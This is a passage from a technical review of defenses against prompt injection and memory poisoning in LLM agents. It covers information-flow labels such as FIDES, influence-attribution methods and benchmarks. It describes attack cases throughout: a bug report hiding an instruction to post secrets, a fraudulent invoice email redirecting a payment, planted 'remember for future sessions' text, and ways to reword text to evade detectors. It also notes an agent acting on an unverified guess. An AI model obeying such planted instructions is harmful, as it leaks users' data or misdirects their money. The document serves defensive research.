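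That zero is the count after a manual review; AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks on. Costa and colleagues found, for example, that the benchmark sometimes counted an attack as successful as soon as the agent tried to call a tool, even if the policy had blocked the call. They had also labelled a field untrusted whenever at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This fairly tests whether the checks work given correct labels, but a company deploying an agent won't know the attacks in advance, so the result gives little idea of how often real labels would be wrong.

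*Language-Based Agent Control* found that CaMeL and its own system, ELBA, resisted all 105 attacks in the benchmark without policy checks, with every model tested. By contrast, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, probably because it lets its main model open variables. Costa and colleagues' most restrictive agent, which could pass variables along but never read them, also resisted every attack without checks.

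Security cost the agents many completed tasks. The table gives the results for OpenAI's o1, the stronger of the two models in the 2025 study, when there was no attack:

| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

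Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of checks. With GPT-4o, the difference was 8 points. But with o1, the unprotected agent completed about 84% of tasks, compared with about 61% for FIDES. FIDES had no advantage over the basic agent with checks in the travel environment. The policies there let many tools run in an untrusted context as long as they leaked nothing, so hiding text from the model brought little benefit and made the tasks harder.

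Many of the failures in banking were intended. About 44% of the banking tasks depended on data the agent had to read first, and many required it to open a file and follow the instructions inside. An agent that refuses to act on untrusted text can't follow such instructions unless someone decides that the file is safe.

A few of the successes were less impressive than they look. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions, so the model saw only trusted details such as dates and amounts. It decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without looking at the description. This broke no rule because the context was still trusted, but an agent that guesses without seeing the data may easily guess wrong.

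### How often a person has to approve

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that such comparisons measure the drawbacks of the checks but miss a benefit. Many commercial agents already ask the user to approve each consequential action. With labels, the agent needs to ask only when a call fails the policy. They therefore measure autonomy in two ways. The first, approval load, is the total number of calls that fail the policy across all the tasks the agent completes. The second, TCR@k, is the share of tasks it completes with at most *k* approvals each, so TCR@0 is the share it completes without any approvals.

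These measures also correct a mismatch in earlier studies, which compared protected agents that could not ask for approval (TCR@0) with unprotected agents that could take any action (TCR@∞).

The paper also introduces Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES that takes the labels and policies into account. Before opening a hidden variable, the main model must explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the contents, in which case FIDES relabels them as trusted and opening the variable doesn't taint the context. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email contains ten tasks that each require a sensitive tool. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls.

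On AgentDojo with GPT-5, the most recent model in the study, the four agents scored as follows:

| Agent | Completed, unlimited approvals | Completed, no approvals | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

Labels alone cut the approval load by about a fifth without reducing the number of completed tasks. Prudentia cut it by 86% and completed slightly more tasks than any of the others, but it seems to need a capable model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES did (42.5% against 50.3%), and its approval load was three times as high. GPT-4o apparently didn't understand the policies well enough to plan around them, as Prudentia requires.

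Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit through a browser. Between 14.6% and 61.1% of the attacks diverted a basic agent, depending on the model and the site. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. However, WASP tests the easiest case for this kind of defense, because the user's tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither requires the agent to read what other people have written.

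In these experiments, Kolluri and colleagues assumed, without testing real people, that a person would approve every flagged call in a task the agent went on to complete and would stop any call that came from an attack. People who see many such requests tend to click through them, which is a good reason to want fewer. But each endorsement can also authorise more than a single approval does. A user who endorses the email with ten jobs and overlooks an eleventh, planted by an attacker, has authorised that one too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends that any such relaxation be backed by a policy and checked while the agent runs.

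Prudentia is also expensive to run. With GPT-4o, the average banking task cost 0.38 US cents for the basic agent with labels, 1.54 for FIDES and 3.86 for Prudentia. Kolluri and colleagues did not try to reduce the cost, and much of it came from long instructions that a developer could probably shorten or train into the model.

### Support in Microsoft's products

Label enforcement is now available as an experimental feature in two Microsoft tools. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced a version of FIDES for Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. A developer labels the data that each tool returns and specifies which tools may run in an untrusted context. By default, the software hides untrusted results in variables and sends questions about them to an isolated model. If a call violates the policy, the software can block it or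 ask the user.

The post describes an attack on an agent that sorts GitHub bug reports. A public bug report contains a hidden instruction to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a comment. In the example, the developer has turned off the hiding of untrusted text, so the main model reads the instruction and may well obey it. The agent is allowed to open the file, but reading its private contents raises the context label to private. Because the comment tool accepts only public data, the software blocks the comment. If the instruction had told the agent to overwrite a file instead, the integrity check would have stopped it.

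Agent Framework departs from the 2025 design in one respect. Under the paper's rule, a file that the agent opened after reading the bug report would be untrusted, because the report could have influenced the choice of file. In Agent Framework, the developer's label on the data takes priority, so the file comes back as trusted. The context as a whole remains untrusted either way, so a tool that requires a trusted context still won't run.

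The May post and Microsoft's documentation disagree about which label a tool's output gets when the developer doesn't assign one. The post says the software treats it as trusted and public, while the documentation gives the default as untrusted and public. The second default is much safer, because under the first, an attacker's text arriving through an unlabeled email tool would be fully trusted. Given the disagreement, it is safer for developers to set the default explicitly. The documentation also describes a trial mode that applies the labels without blocking anything, so that developers can estimate how many legitimate calls the policy would stop.

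GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has a simpler version, enabled by the `FIDES_IFC` setting. It keeps one label for the whole context, updates it after each tool result and attaches it to each tool call. According to Microsoft, it enforces policies only for selected tools on GitHub's MCP server and doesn't yet support other MCP servers. Agent Framework covers more, but it also has the problem that FIDES was designed to reduce. If untrusted text enters the main model's context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes that text.

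## Can a system tell which source actually influenced an output?

If an agent retrieves twenty documents and one of them is untrusted, the join rule makes the whole answer untrusted, even if that document had no effect on it. Security researchers use the term "label creep" for this spread of restrictive labels. To limit it, several research groups have tried to work out which inputs affected an output, so the system can drop the labels of the rest.

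A model computes every token from its whole input, so strictly speaking every document has some effect. A practical method has to decide how to measure that effect and how much of it counts. It also has to handle attackers who want to hide their text's influence on the output.

### Answering again without the untrusted documents

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed testing whether the model could have given nearly the same answer from more trusted documents alone. With two labels, the procedure is:

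1. The model writes a draft answer from all the documents.
2. The software removes the untrusted documents and measures how likely the model would have been to write the same draft from the trusted ones.
3. If the draft is still nearly as likely, the software discards it and has the model write a new answer from the trusted documents only. The new answer gets the label "trusted". Otherwise, the draft stands and keeps the label "untrusted".

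The measure in the second step is perplexity. If the model gives the *n* tokens of the draft the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the perplexity is (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and 2 means it was on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The software drops the untrusted documents if

perplexity(draft | trusted documents) − perplexity(draft | all documents) ≤ λ,

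where λ is a tolerance that the developer sets.

In one of Siddiqui and colleagues' examples, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A trusted search result gives about 8.4 million as of 2021, and an untrusted one gives around 8 million. The model's draft says 8.4 million. Suppose, using invented figures, that the draft's perplexity is 1.10 with both results and 1.15 with the trusted one alone. The difference of 0.05 is below the 0.2 tolerance the team used for agents, so the model answers again from the trusted result and the answer counts as trusted. If only the untrusted result had contained the population, removing it might have raised the perplexity to 3, and the answer would have stayed untrusted.

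The same test would separate the two possible drafts in the invoice case. If the agent's draft pays account 4417, the signed record alone explains it, so the software can drop the email and let the agent pay. If the draft pays 9032, it is very unlikely without the email, so the payment stays untrusted and the policy blocks it.

The method's safety comes from the third step. The model that writes the final trusted answer never receives the untrusted documents, so nothing in them can enter the answer. If the software wrongly decides that an important document didn't matter, the answer is worse but its label is still correct. This holds even if an attacker misleads the perplexity test, provided the original labels are right.

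Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. They wrote 40 conversations for the agent test, including 20 in which the trusted document was enough. The smaller model upgraded the label in 17 of those 20 and the larger in 19. The results were weaker on questions about pairs of news articles. An upgrade was possible for 647 of the 3,465 questions, and the smaller model found 57% of these upgrades while the larger found only 39%. In roughly a fifth of the cases where the models upgraded a label, they had dropped a document that the reference answer needed.

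Asking the model which documents it had used worked less well, finding 45% of the possible upgrades in the agent test with the smaller model and 80% with the larger.

These are old models and the agent test is small. The results also depend heavily on λ, and the best value differed between datasets, so a developer would have to tune it for each application. With a simple ranking of labels, the method adds at most a few model calls per answer. The number of extra calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents if every document has its own label and no label outranks another. An attacker can also make the agent less useful by adding distracting text that stops the software from upgrading the label.

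### RTBAS: selecting the relevant text first

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) selects the relevant text before the agent writes its next message. It divides the agent's history into regions, such as the body of one email, each with its own label. A screener marks the regions that the next step depends on, and the system joins their labels. The system then blanks out every region whose label is more restrictive than the joined label and gives the model the remaining history. If the model proposes a tool call that the joined label doesn't permit, the system asks the user.

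For the invoice, a good screener would mark the user's request and the supplier record as relevant, but not the email. The system would blank out the email, and the agent could pay account 4417 without asking anyone. If the screener also marked the email as relevant, the agent would read it, and the payment would need the user's approval. A screener's mistake can cause an unnecessary question or leave the agent without information it needs, but it can't cause the system to label a message as trusted if the model wrote it after reading untrusted text.

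Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. The first, a model judge, is a second language model that receives the history with its regions numbered and lists the ones that matter. The second uses attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes a new one. The agent writes a preliminary message, and a small open model then uses its own attention weights and their gradients to estimate how much less likely each part of that message would be without each earlier token. A small neural network uses these scores to decide whether each region matters. The team trained this network on 40 labelled test cases from AgentDojo, and it was right 81% of the time on test data.

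On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. In one case, the injected text was in material labelled as the user's own writing, so the system didn't track it. Without an attack, the agent completed about 10% fewer tasks with the model judge and 7.4% fewer with the attention screener. The losses were much larger in the Slack environment, where it completed only 22% and 33% of tasks, respectively. Many of those tasks require the agent to read an untrusted website and act on its contents, so a trusted label would have been wrong with any screener. The test also refused every flagged call automatically, whereas a real user could have approved some.

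Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 cases in which an agent might disclose private data, such as a credit card number. Asking before every tool call produced a 30% rate of unnecessary requests, compared with 8% for the model judge and 16% for the attention screener. The judge and the screener roughly doubled the running cost on banking tasks, from 1.5 US cents per task to 3.2 with the judge and 2.8 with the screener. They also doubled the running time.

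RTBAS treats a region without a label as trusted and public, the riskier of the two defaults Microsoft has described for Agent Framework. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend giving unlabelled documents the most restrictive label.

### Geometric Information Flow: how far a small change would carry

Both of these methods use rough measures of influence. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) offers a measure backed by a mathematical proof. Geometric Information Flow (GIF) scores how strongly one span of the input, such as a sentence in an email, can affect the next token the model writes.

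A model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. In the definition of GIF, random noise U with a small variance τ changes the embeddings of one span, while the rest of the input stays fixed. The model then produces its next token, Y. The information flow is the mutual information I(U; Y), which measures how much an observer could learn about the noise from the token. It is zero if the noise makes no difference to the token.

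Calculating this exactly would mean averaging the model's output over every possible value of the noise. GIF instead uses derivatives to approximate the model's behaviour close to the actual input. They go into a matrix

M = JᵀWᵀFWJ.

J describes how the model's internal state moves when the span's embeddings change slightly, and W converts that state into a score for every possible next token. F converts changes in these scores into changes in the token probabilities *p*, and equals diag(p) − ppᵀ. The GIF score is then

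GIF(τ) = ½ log det(I + τM),

where *I* is the identity matrix. It is never more than (τ/2) times the sum of M's diagonal entries, which is cheaper to estimate and is what the software uses in practice.

Štorek and colleagues prove that I(U; Y) ≤ GIF(τ) + o(τ) as τ approaches zero. The term o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. They checked the proof with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical arguments line by line. It has four important limits:

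- It assumes that the model responds almost linearly to small changes in the span. Within some distance of the original embeddings, the error in the linear approximation must be at most a constant times the square of the change. The proof doesn't supply the distance or the constant for any real model.
- The bound holds only in the limit of very small noise. Replacing one account number with another is a large change, and the theorem gives no bound on its effect.
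- It covers one span and one next token, not a whole answer or a series of tool calls.
- The software estimates the score with random probes. The accuracy of that estimate comes from an earlier result, which the Lean proof takes as given.

The second limit matters in ordinary cases. When the model is almost certain of its next token, F is close to zero, and so is the score of every span. For a choice between two tokens, F is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the likelier token. This is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.0001 when it is 99.99% sure. Suppose an agent copies 9032 from the email with near certainty. A tiny change to the email's embeddings wouldn't alter the digits, so the email's score could be very low even though it was the only reason the agent wrote them. Štorek and colleagues' system partly avoids this by ranking the input tokens against each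 other instead of comparing their scores with a fixed threshold.

In GIF's illustrative example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. Of the flow into the recommendation, GIF attributes 82 bits to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the remaining text.

The team tested the rankings by measuring how well they separated runs in which an agent broke a security policy from runs in which it didn't. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen run with a violation scores higher than a randomly chosen one without, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over six open-weight models, using the 50 highest-ranked tokens. The attention method is the team's reimplementation of the one in RTBAS.

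| Benchmark | GIF | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (prompt injection) | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB (prompt injection through MCP tools) | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM (leaks of private data) | 0.75 | 0.57 |

When the test used only the top five tokens, GIF's advantage was larger on AgentDojo and MSB but smaller on AgentDAM. All these figures rely on the benchmarks' record of which tokens belonged to the attack, which a deployed system wouldn't have. In a more realistic test, GIF picked out the one to three most influential spans and a language model decided whether to allow the action. This worked about as well as giving the same model the full history, or better. When GIF supplied one span, it also used about a third as many tokens on the two prompt-injection benchmarks. However, the proof doesn't cover the language model's decision.

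GIF needs access to a model's internals, which companies with closed models don't provide. Štorek and colleagues found that they could compute the scores on a 0.6-billion-parameter model instead of the agent's own model, even when the agent's model was 200 times larger. The detection score (F1, explained below) changed by at most 0.7 percentage points. This makes GIF much more practical, but the theorem then applies to the smaller model, whose derivatives GIF uses, and no longer to the agent's model.

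### NeuroTaint: auditing a run afterwards

NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Ghost in the Agent*, looks for evidence of influence in the log of a finished run. It builds a graph of the agent's tool calls, in which each link records that data from one call may have reached another. For every consequential call, it collects the untrusted sources with a path to that call and compares their text with the call's arguments in four stages, starting with the cheapest:

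1. **Marker.** NeuroTaint adds a unique random string to a source's text when the agent reads it. If the string turns up in a later call, the agent has copied from that source.
2. **Overlap.** It finds the longest sequence that the two texts share in the same order, and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A result of 0.15 or more normally counts as a match.
3. **Meaning.** It converts both texts into embeddings and measures their similarity, with a usual threshold of 0.60. This can detect a paraphrase.
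4. **Fragments.** It splits a long source into short pieces and compares each with the call, so that one planted sentence doesn't get lost in a long web page.

NeuroTaint's threshold for overlap is very low. If it counts words, a ten-word message that shares two words with a web page, in the same order, scores 0.2, which is enough for a match.

Text can also influence an action without reappearing in it. For example, an email might persuade the agent to delay a payment, and nothing in the delay would resemble the email. If all four stages find nothing, NeuroTaint gives a language model two versions of the history: the original, and one in which a neutral placeholder such as "No relevant information found" replaces the suspect source. The model predicts whether the agent would still have made the call in the second version and rates its confidence. If it predicts that the agent would not have,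 NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the call.

NeuroTaint can also follow data from one session to another. When the agent saves a note, NeuroTaint stores the note's trust labels with it, and it saves the graph when the session ends. If the agent later retrieves the note, NeuroTaint restores the labels and the graph, so it can connect a report the agent writes on Thursday to a document the agent read on Monday. Retrieving the note doesn't trigger a warning by itself, because NeuroTaint still runs the text comparisons on the later call and, if necessary, puts the question to the model.

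### Does NeuroTaint outperform FIDES?

Cai and colleagues compared NeuroTaint with a version of FIDES on TaintBench, a benchmark they built with 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted text is supposed to influence a consequential call in only half of the scenarios.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Influence correctly reported | 187 of 200 | 108 of 200 |
| False alarms | 16 of 200 | 106 of 200 |
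| Precision (share of reports that were correct) | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall (share of real cases reported) | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 0.928 | 0.522 |

The gap is large, but the two systems are designed for different tasks. FIDES checks before a call runs whether untrusted text *could* have affected it. The check is deliberately cautious, so it also reports calls that the text didn't affect. NeuroTaint estimates afterward whether the text *did* affect the call, which is also what TaintBench measures. NeuroTaint's audit starts after the agent has finished, so it can't stop a payment.

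FIDES's conservative tracking explains its false alarms but not its 92 misses. A detector that reported influence in every scenario would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, well above the baseline's 0.522. A system that treats all possible influence as actual should get similar scores, except where its labels are lost between sessions.

The baseline seems narrower than the FIDES that Costa and colleagues designed. Cai and colleagues describe the baseline as looking for known paths between tools. They say it misses attacks such as a poisoned search result that makes an agent send its research to an attacker's web address. Under the original FIDES rules, reading that result would have made the agent's context untrusted, and a policy requiring a trusted context would have blocked the call that sends the research.

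The results for individual frameworks also suggest a problem with the setup. On four of the 20 frameworks (Google ADK, AgentScope, browser-use and Skyvern), the baseline reported nothing in 80 scenarios. Without those four, its F1 rises to about 0.58. On two older benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, the systems' F1 scores differed by 0.001 or less. Those benchmarks label unsafe behaviour instead of influence, so they don't test NeuroTaint's main claim, but they don't support a large general advantage either.

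Part of NeuroTaint's score may come from how the benchmark works. The same team wrote the scenarios and the detector, and the scenarios cover the three kinds of influence that the detector looks for. Cai and colleagues fixed the scenarios and their labels before comparing the systems, which reduces the risk of tuning one to the other. But they also used a much stricter similarity threshold, 0.95, for "safe-control policies". If these are the policies for the scenarios without influence, the stricter threshold made false alarms less likely in the only scenarios where they could occur.

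The labels also record each scenario's intended outcome, even when a run turns out differently. When Cai and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent's model, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 to 0.547. They attribute the drop to the stronger model stopping some attacks before they reached a consequential call. The benchmark counts those runs as misses, although there was no influence to detect.

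The question about the hypothetical history is probably the weakest part of the method. It identified 37 of the 40 cases that depended on it, but the model only predicts what the agent would have done. Running the agent again without the source, several times to allow for chance, would give better evidence but take more computation. An attacker could also manipulate the prediction, because the model has to read the original history, including any text the attacker has addressed to it.

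### Tracing a false answer to the document behind it

If a user reports a false answer, the operator will want to find and remove the document responsible. The simplest test is to remove one retrieved document at a time and check whether the false answer disappears. Siddiqui and colleagues' search can do something similar if each document has its own label. In a test with 14 invented personal records per question, the search had to find every smallest set of records that contained the answer, out of 16,384 possible combinations. It found exactly the right sets for 86% of the questions.

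Those records were honest, however, and an attacker can defeat the simple test by planting several copies of the same claim. The PoisonedRAG attack used five texts per question. If any one of the five is enough to produce the false answer, removing a single text doesn't change the answer, so the test finds that none of them had any influence. NeuroTaint's last step has the same weakness, because it replaces sources one at a time.

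One remedy is the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing credit among members of a group. It adds the documents in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes when added. In this example, whichever planted text comes first produces the false answer, and the other four add nothing. Each comes first among the five in a fifth of the orders, so each gets a value of 1/5, while the remaining documents get zero. An exact calculation for 20 documents could involve 2²⁰ (about a million) sets, so in practice software would have to estimate the values from a sample. Siddiqui and colleagues used a shortcut based on Shapley values to discard irrelevant documents, which raised their score on the personal records from 81% to 86%.

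Trust labels offer a remedy that requires less computation. If the operator removes all the untrusted documents together and the false answer disappears, at least one of them was needed to produce it, however many copies the attacker planted. The operator can then restore them in groups, for example by author or website, to find the ones responsible.

Even a perfect trace shows only which document the model relied on. If the trace of a failed payment leads to the signed supplier record, the operator still needs another source to confirm that the account number in the record was wrong, and further evidence to tell whether it was a mistake or a forgery.

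### Which methods keep a guarantee?

Permissive propagation and RTBAS keep a guarantee because they withhold text from the model. They use their estimates of influence only to choose what to withhold. If the labels are correct and the model writes a payment without having received the email, the email can't have supplied the account number, even if the software misjudged how important the email was.

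The guarantee has a gap similar to the one in FIDES. The untrusted text can still affect whether the software withholds it, because the perplexity test and the screener both depend on it. With two labels, an attacker can therefore choose whether the agent works from trusted text alone or works from everything and needs approval for its actions. A fraudster could use this to delay a payment to Harrow Paper, but not to redirect it without someone's approval.

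GIF and NeuroTaint only estimate influence. If a system removed an untrusted label because of a low score, a wrong estimate could let a harmful action through, since the model would already have read the attacker's text. An attacker who knew the method could also write text to get a low score. Against NeuroTaint, they might reword an instruction until its similarity fell below 0.60, or plant it in several sources. Against GIF, they could try out wordings on a small open model, since the scores carry over well from one model to another. The published tests of both systems used scenarios and attacks that weren't written to evade these scores, so they don't show how hard evasion would be.

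Estimates of this kind are safer when used to choose which text to withhold. For example, GIF could replace the attention screener in RTBAS, and its errors would then deprive the agent of some useful information without weakening the guarantee. Such estimates are also useful for investigating an incident, when a person can check the result before deleting anything.

Withholding text can also hide a disagreement between sources, as it did when FIDES kept Harrow Paper's email from the main model. Some part of the system has to read both documents to notice the conflict, even if the part that makes the payment reads only one.

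## What happens to trust labels when an agent stores and reuses information?

The labels in FIDES last for one run of the agent. Many agents also have a long-term memory, where they save notes in one session and read them in later ones. If the memory saves only a note's text and not its label, a claim from a stranger's email can look like the agent's own knowledge when the agent reads it weeks later.

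### How text gets into memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which agents write to long-term memory:

- **Explicit instruction.** The agent reads a request to remember something and stores it.
- **Standing policy.** The system message tells the agent to save relevant or important information, and the model decides what qualifies.
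- **Compaction.** When the session ends or the model's input grows too long, the model summarises the history and stores the summary.
- **Learned procedure.** After finishing a task, the agent writes up the steps as a skill it can reuse.

An outsider can exploit any of these without direct access to the memory. A web page can contain the words "remember for future sessions", or repeat a claim until the summary includes it. It can also state a false fact that counts as relevant under the standing policy.

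Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attacks of six types. They ran it on two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. They first checked whether the planted content reached the agent's memory. They then opened a new session, asked a related question and checked whether the stored entry affected the response. The "used" columns count only attacks that had reached the memory.

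| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used | HERMES: stored | HERMES: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command triggered by the user's reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repetition before a summary | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plain false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
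| Harmful step in a learned skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates for a plain false fact gives a success rate of about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on HERMES. HERMES saves information more freely and summarises its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also copies its memory into the system message at the start of each session, and models are trained to give the system message the most authority. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

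PromptArmor, the best of four prompt-injection filters, detected 84% of these attacks when they contained recognisable commands or repetition, but only 43% of the rest, which included the plain false facts. The results come from a single model, and a language model judged whether each attack had worked. In the email, Slack and web tests, the planted text arrived in a block marked as external, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted.

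### How a note loses its origin

An agent's summary can remove both the wording of an attack and the evidence of where it came from. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a web page that says to resume workflow "PM-A011" when setting up monitors. The agent stores this as a "user workflow memory", and in a later task the workflow seems to be the user's own habit. They call this laundering, and tested it with six small open models on scenarios based on AgentDojo. Between 96% and 100% of the summaries presented outside content as the user's history or as an established procedure. The summary prompt did not ask the models to keep track of sources, so the figures show what happens without that instruction.

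*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes two more ways to make an untrusted claim look trustworthy. A trusted tool can repeat text that an attacker gave it, or the attacker can plant the same claim in several places so that it appears to have independent support.

For the invoice, suppose that on Monday the user asks the agent to sort the inbox and save useful notes about suppliers. The agent reads the fraudulent email and stores "Harrow Paper's account ends in 9032". On Thursday the user asks it to pay Harrow Paper, and the agent finds the note before it looks for the signed record. Under the basic labelled loop, the labels would change as follows:

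| Step | Label discarded after the session | Label saved with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: agent reads the email | U | U |
| Agent writes the note | U | U |
| Memory stores the note | text only | text and label U |
| Thursday: user asks for the payment | context T | context T |
| Agent retrieves the note | note counts as the agent's own knowledge, T | T ⊔ U = U |
| Agent proposes paying 9032 | T, so the payment goes through | U, so the code blocks it |

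*MemLineage* (2026), which describes a memory system that keeps such labels, attributes the problem to FIDES's assumption that label state belongs to a single run. That system and Cai and colleagues' NeuroTaint both avoid this problem by saving the label with the note. A memory system could instead treat every unlabelled note as untrusted, but the agent would then taint its context whenever it read its own memory.

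### Labelling the note correctly

A system that can store labels still has to choose one for each note. The safest choice is the session's context label, but a note based only on the signed record would then be labelled untrusted if the agent had also read the email. *AgentKernel* (2026) instead labels each note by the passages that support it. This keeps more notes usable, but an attacker who can blur the boundary between passages may get a note labelled as more trusted than it should be. AgentKernel leaves this risk in place and relies on a separate list of permitted actions to limit the damage.

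Xu and colleagues apply the join to each claim within a note, so a claim has no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it. The software stores this authority in a field that the model can't edit, so writing "confirmed by the user" in a note has no effect. Authority can rise only if the platform records a real confirmation for the specific action. External notes can inform the agent's reading, but payments and other consequential actions need this confirmation. In their tests, this rule stopped every unauthorised high-risk action, provided that the platform had recorded the sources correctly.

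Louck's design also allows an action if at least two independent trusted sources support the value it depends on. Copies of one web page don't count as independent. Louck tested the rules with a model checker, a program that works through every possible sequence of steps. The checker found no violations in the 3,270 reachable states of a small version of the system with three memory slots and at most two sessions. The result assumes that every channel is labeled correctly. It also covers only actions, so an untrusted note can still make an answer wrong.

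*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tests a memory system that limits how far a low-trust source can change an agent's beliefs. When an attacker passed a false claim through a trusted tool, the attack always succeeded if the claim took on the tool's label and never succeeded if it kept its original label. The system can't yet track labels through tools by itself, so the paper leaves open how to obtain the correct labels that prevented the attack. The limit also made the agent give too little weight to true corrections from low-trust sources.

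### The Misattribution Gap

If nobody records where a memory came from, a developer may blame the model for what the memory caused. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) call this the "Misattribution Gap". They studied three agents that shared a database of company policies and wrote a report together. An attacker uploaded one document written to look like a compliance policy, and it led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers in the report that the real rules prohibited.

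The attacker uploads a document containing a false rule, the database stores it without a trust label, and an agent retrieves it alongside genuine policies and follows it. The database also stores the agents' reports, so agents in later sessions may find the false rule repeated in the company's own documents.

Of 70 planted documents, 65 made the agents disclose more identifiers than they otherwise did. In 59 of those 65 cases, the agent cited the document as authority in its reasoning before complying. In a longer test of the 14 most effective documents, the share of outputs without prohibited identifiers fell to about 19% of its starting level within five sessions and was no higher after 20. The measured harm depends heavily on the method used. A text search found the prohibited fields in 19% of outputs, while a language model judge found them in 88%.

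According to the study's abstract, four safety classifiers made no detections over 510 checkpoints, the points at which they examined the document or the agents' output. But the detailed results show that two of the four did flag some content. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the final reports, and WildGuard flagged 30% of them, as well as 14% of the documents at upload. Granite Guardian flagged nothing. AprielGuard, which its developers trained to detect memory poisoning, also flagged nothing at 508 checkpoints.

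The abstract also overstates how often failures were attributed to the model, giving the figure as all 64 of the failures examined. Ahad and colleagues used three published methods for diagnosing agent failures, and only one attributed all 64 to the model. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified all 64 as ambiguous. An investigator could easily have reached the wrong conclusion from these results, but they don't show that every method would lead to one.

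Ahad and colleagues prove that a misaligned model could produce the same session logs as a model with a poisoned memory, so the logs alone can't always distinguish the two. Removing documents one at a time and rerunning the agents worked better, identifying the planted document in 21 of 24 usable attack scenarios and raising no false alarms in 14 harmless ones. Each attack used a single document, so there were no other planted copies to hide the effect of removing it.

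The study also found that FIDES lost the document's label between sessions in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101. When Ahad and colleagues stored an "external" label with the document, they blocked 107 of the 110 attacks. In documents with that label, their software matched text patterns to find and remove instructions to include particular fields. An attacker could reword the instruction to avoid those patterns. The label would also disappear if an agent summarised the document and the system stored the summary as internal.

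### Ranking memories by trust

A stored label can also affect which memories the agent retrieves. Karunanidhi tested this in August 2026 on the memory system whose filter had accepted all 360 planted falsehoods. The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the answer to each question appears somewhere in a long chat history. For each of 120 questions, Karunanidhi added three short exchanges that gave the same false answer. The system labelled these exchanges untrusted and the genuine history "internal", a trusted level.

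When the agent asks a question *q*, the system gives each memory *m* the score

score(m) = w_s · sim(q, m) + w_t · τ(m) + …

Here sim is the usual similarity score for retrieval, and τ is the memory's trust level as a number (0 for untrusted, 0.7 for internal and up to 1 for system messages). The weights w_s and w_t set how much each counts. The remaining terms cover factors such as the memory's age. The agent receives the 15 highest-scoring memories.

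If the remaining terms are equal, an untrusted memory outranks an internal one when its advantage in similarity is greater than

0.7 · w_t / w_s.

The product shipped with a trust weight (w_t) of 0.15 and a similarity weight (w_s) of 0.60, so a similarity advantage of 0.175 was enough for a planted memory to outrank genuine evidence. The planted memories reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of about 0.32. Karunanidhi then changed w_t to 0.35 and w_s to 0.45, which raised the necessary advantage to 0.544.

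| Setting | Accuracy | Planted share of retrieved memories | Planted memory ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, no trust term | 30.0% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Attack, w_t = 0.15 | 31.7% | 20.0% | 87% |
| Attack, w_t = 0.35 | 47.5% | 8.8% | 2% |

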